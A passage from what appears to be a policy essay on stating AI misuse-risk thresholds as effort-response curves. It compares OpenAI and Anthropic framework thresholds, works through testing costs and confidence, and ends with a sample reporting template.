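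The reason to publish numbers anyway is that other people can dispute them. It is hard to show that a claim like "AI significantly increases risk" is wrong. But if an analyst writes that a group's chance of getting into a network rises from 60% to 74%, someone else can object to the 74% and run a test. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Critics attacked the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 for understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Yet the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident two months later involved both.

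### Writing a threshold on a curve

A developer can state a limit as a point the curve must stay below, such as "an OC2 attacker who spends $10,000 has less than a 5% chance of success". The 5% should come from the amount of harm society is prepared to accept. Murray and colleagues suggest starting with a limit for a whole category of harm and translating it to the scenario in the model. Suppose the limit for the category is 0.1 events a year and the scenario accounts for a fifth of it, so the scenario's limit is 0.02 events a year. If attackers run 40 campaigns a year and the remaining steps succeed 1% of the time, the average chance of success at the task can be no more than 5%.

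Because the curve never falls, a limit at $10,000 also covers every attacker of that type who spends less, but not those who spend more. If one attacker in ten has a larger budget, and they all succeed, the average chance of success could be as high as 14.5%. A threshold therefore usually needs a second point at a higher budget. If attackers without AI already succeed 4% of the time, the limit should instead apply to the gap between the curves with and without AI.

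Company frameworks in 2026 specify some of these items but not others.

| Threshold | Attacker | Effort | Required success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novice with basic technical training | Not stated | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | AI system working without human help | Not stated | Working exploits for "many" hardened critical systems | Not stated |
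| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Not stated | "Significantly" helps | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team | Millions of dollars, as an example | Team could complete the whole project | Best AI models of 2023, as an example |
| Curve | OC2 | $10,000 | Below 5% | Same attacker without AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use numbers in their tests for automated AI research. One of Anthropic's tests is whether its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of what the staff cost. One of OpenAI's is whether AI delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Neither company states a success rate at a given cost for misuse. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical without saying how often an attack had to work or at what price. Its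 separate framework for legal compliance, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it wants to stay flexible while the field changes. It admits that developers may then have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A threshold on an effort-response curve leaves less room for such differences, but showing that a model is below it is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign's chance of success is below 5%, testers need to run 59 full campaigns on different targets without a single success, which would cost $590,000 at $10,000 each. A model whose true chance is only 1% would still fail this test 45% of the time, so developers would want to run more campaigns and allow a few successes.

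A limit in dollars also needs a date. If the price of an attempt halves, $10,000 buys twice as many, and a model that passed at 4% could reach almost 8% without any change to the model.

### A reporting template

The entries below use the worked example, with illustrative details of the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success event | The agent completes the task on the curve; harm also requires the remaining steps |
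| AI system and access | One named model version and agent software, through an ordinary account |
| Curve | Beta(0.1, 9.9), the same for both groups of attackers |
| Tested range | 100 tasks with 100 attempts each; 22% of tasks solved |
| Extension | To 1,000 attempts: 37%, or 30% to 45% if the exponent is between 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Campaigns and effort distribution | 1,000 campaigns a year of 10 attempts; 50 of 1,000 attempts |
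| Remaining steps | 0.1% for short campaigns, 1% for long ones |
| Comparison without AI | Assumed to be zero |
| Result | About one harmful event every four years |
| Chance | At that rate, 77% of years have no event, 20% have one and 3% have more |
| Ignorance | 50% probability of 0.05 events a year, 40% of 0.26 and 10% of 1.28 |
| Failed checks | Success still rising at 100 attempts; no defenders in the test |
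| Most useful next measurement | How often attackers complete the remaining steps |
| Date | 1 December 2026, for the model version, prices and attacker data |
| Conditions for revision | A new model version; much better public agent software; a published way past the safeguards; a halving of the price per attempt; incident counts outside the predicted range; or six months without a review |
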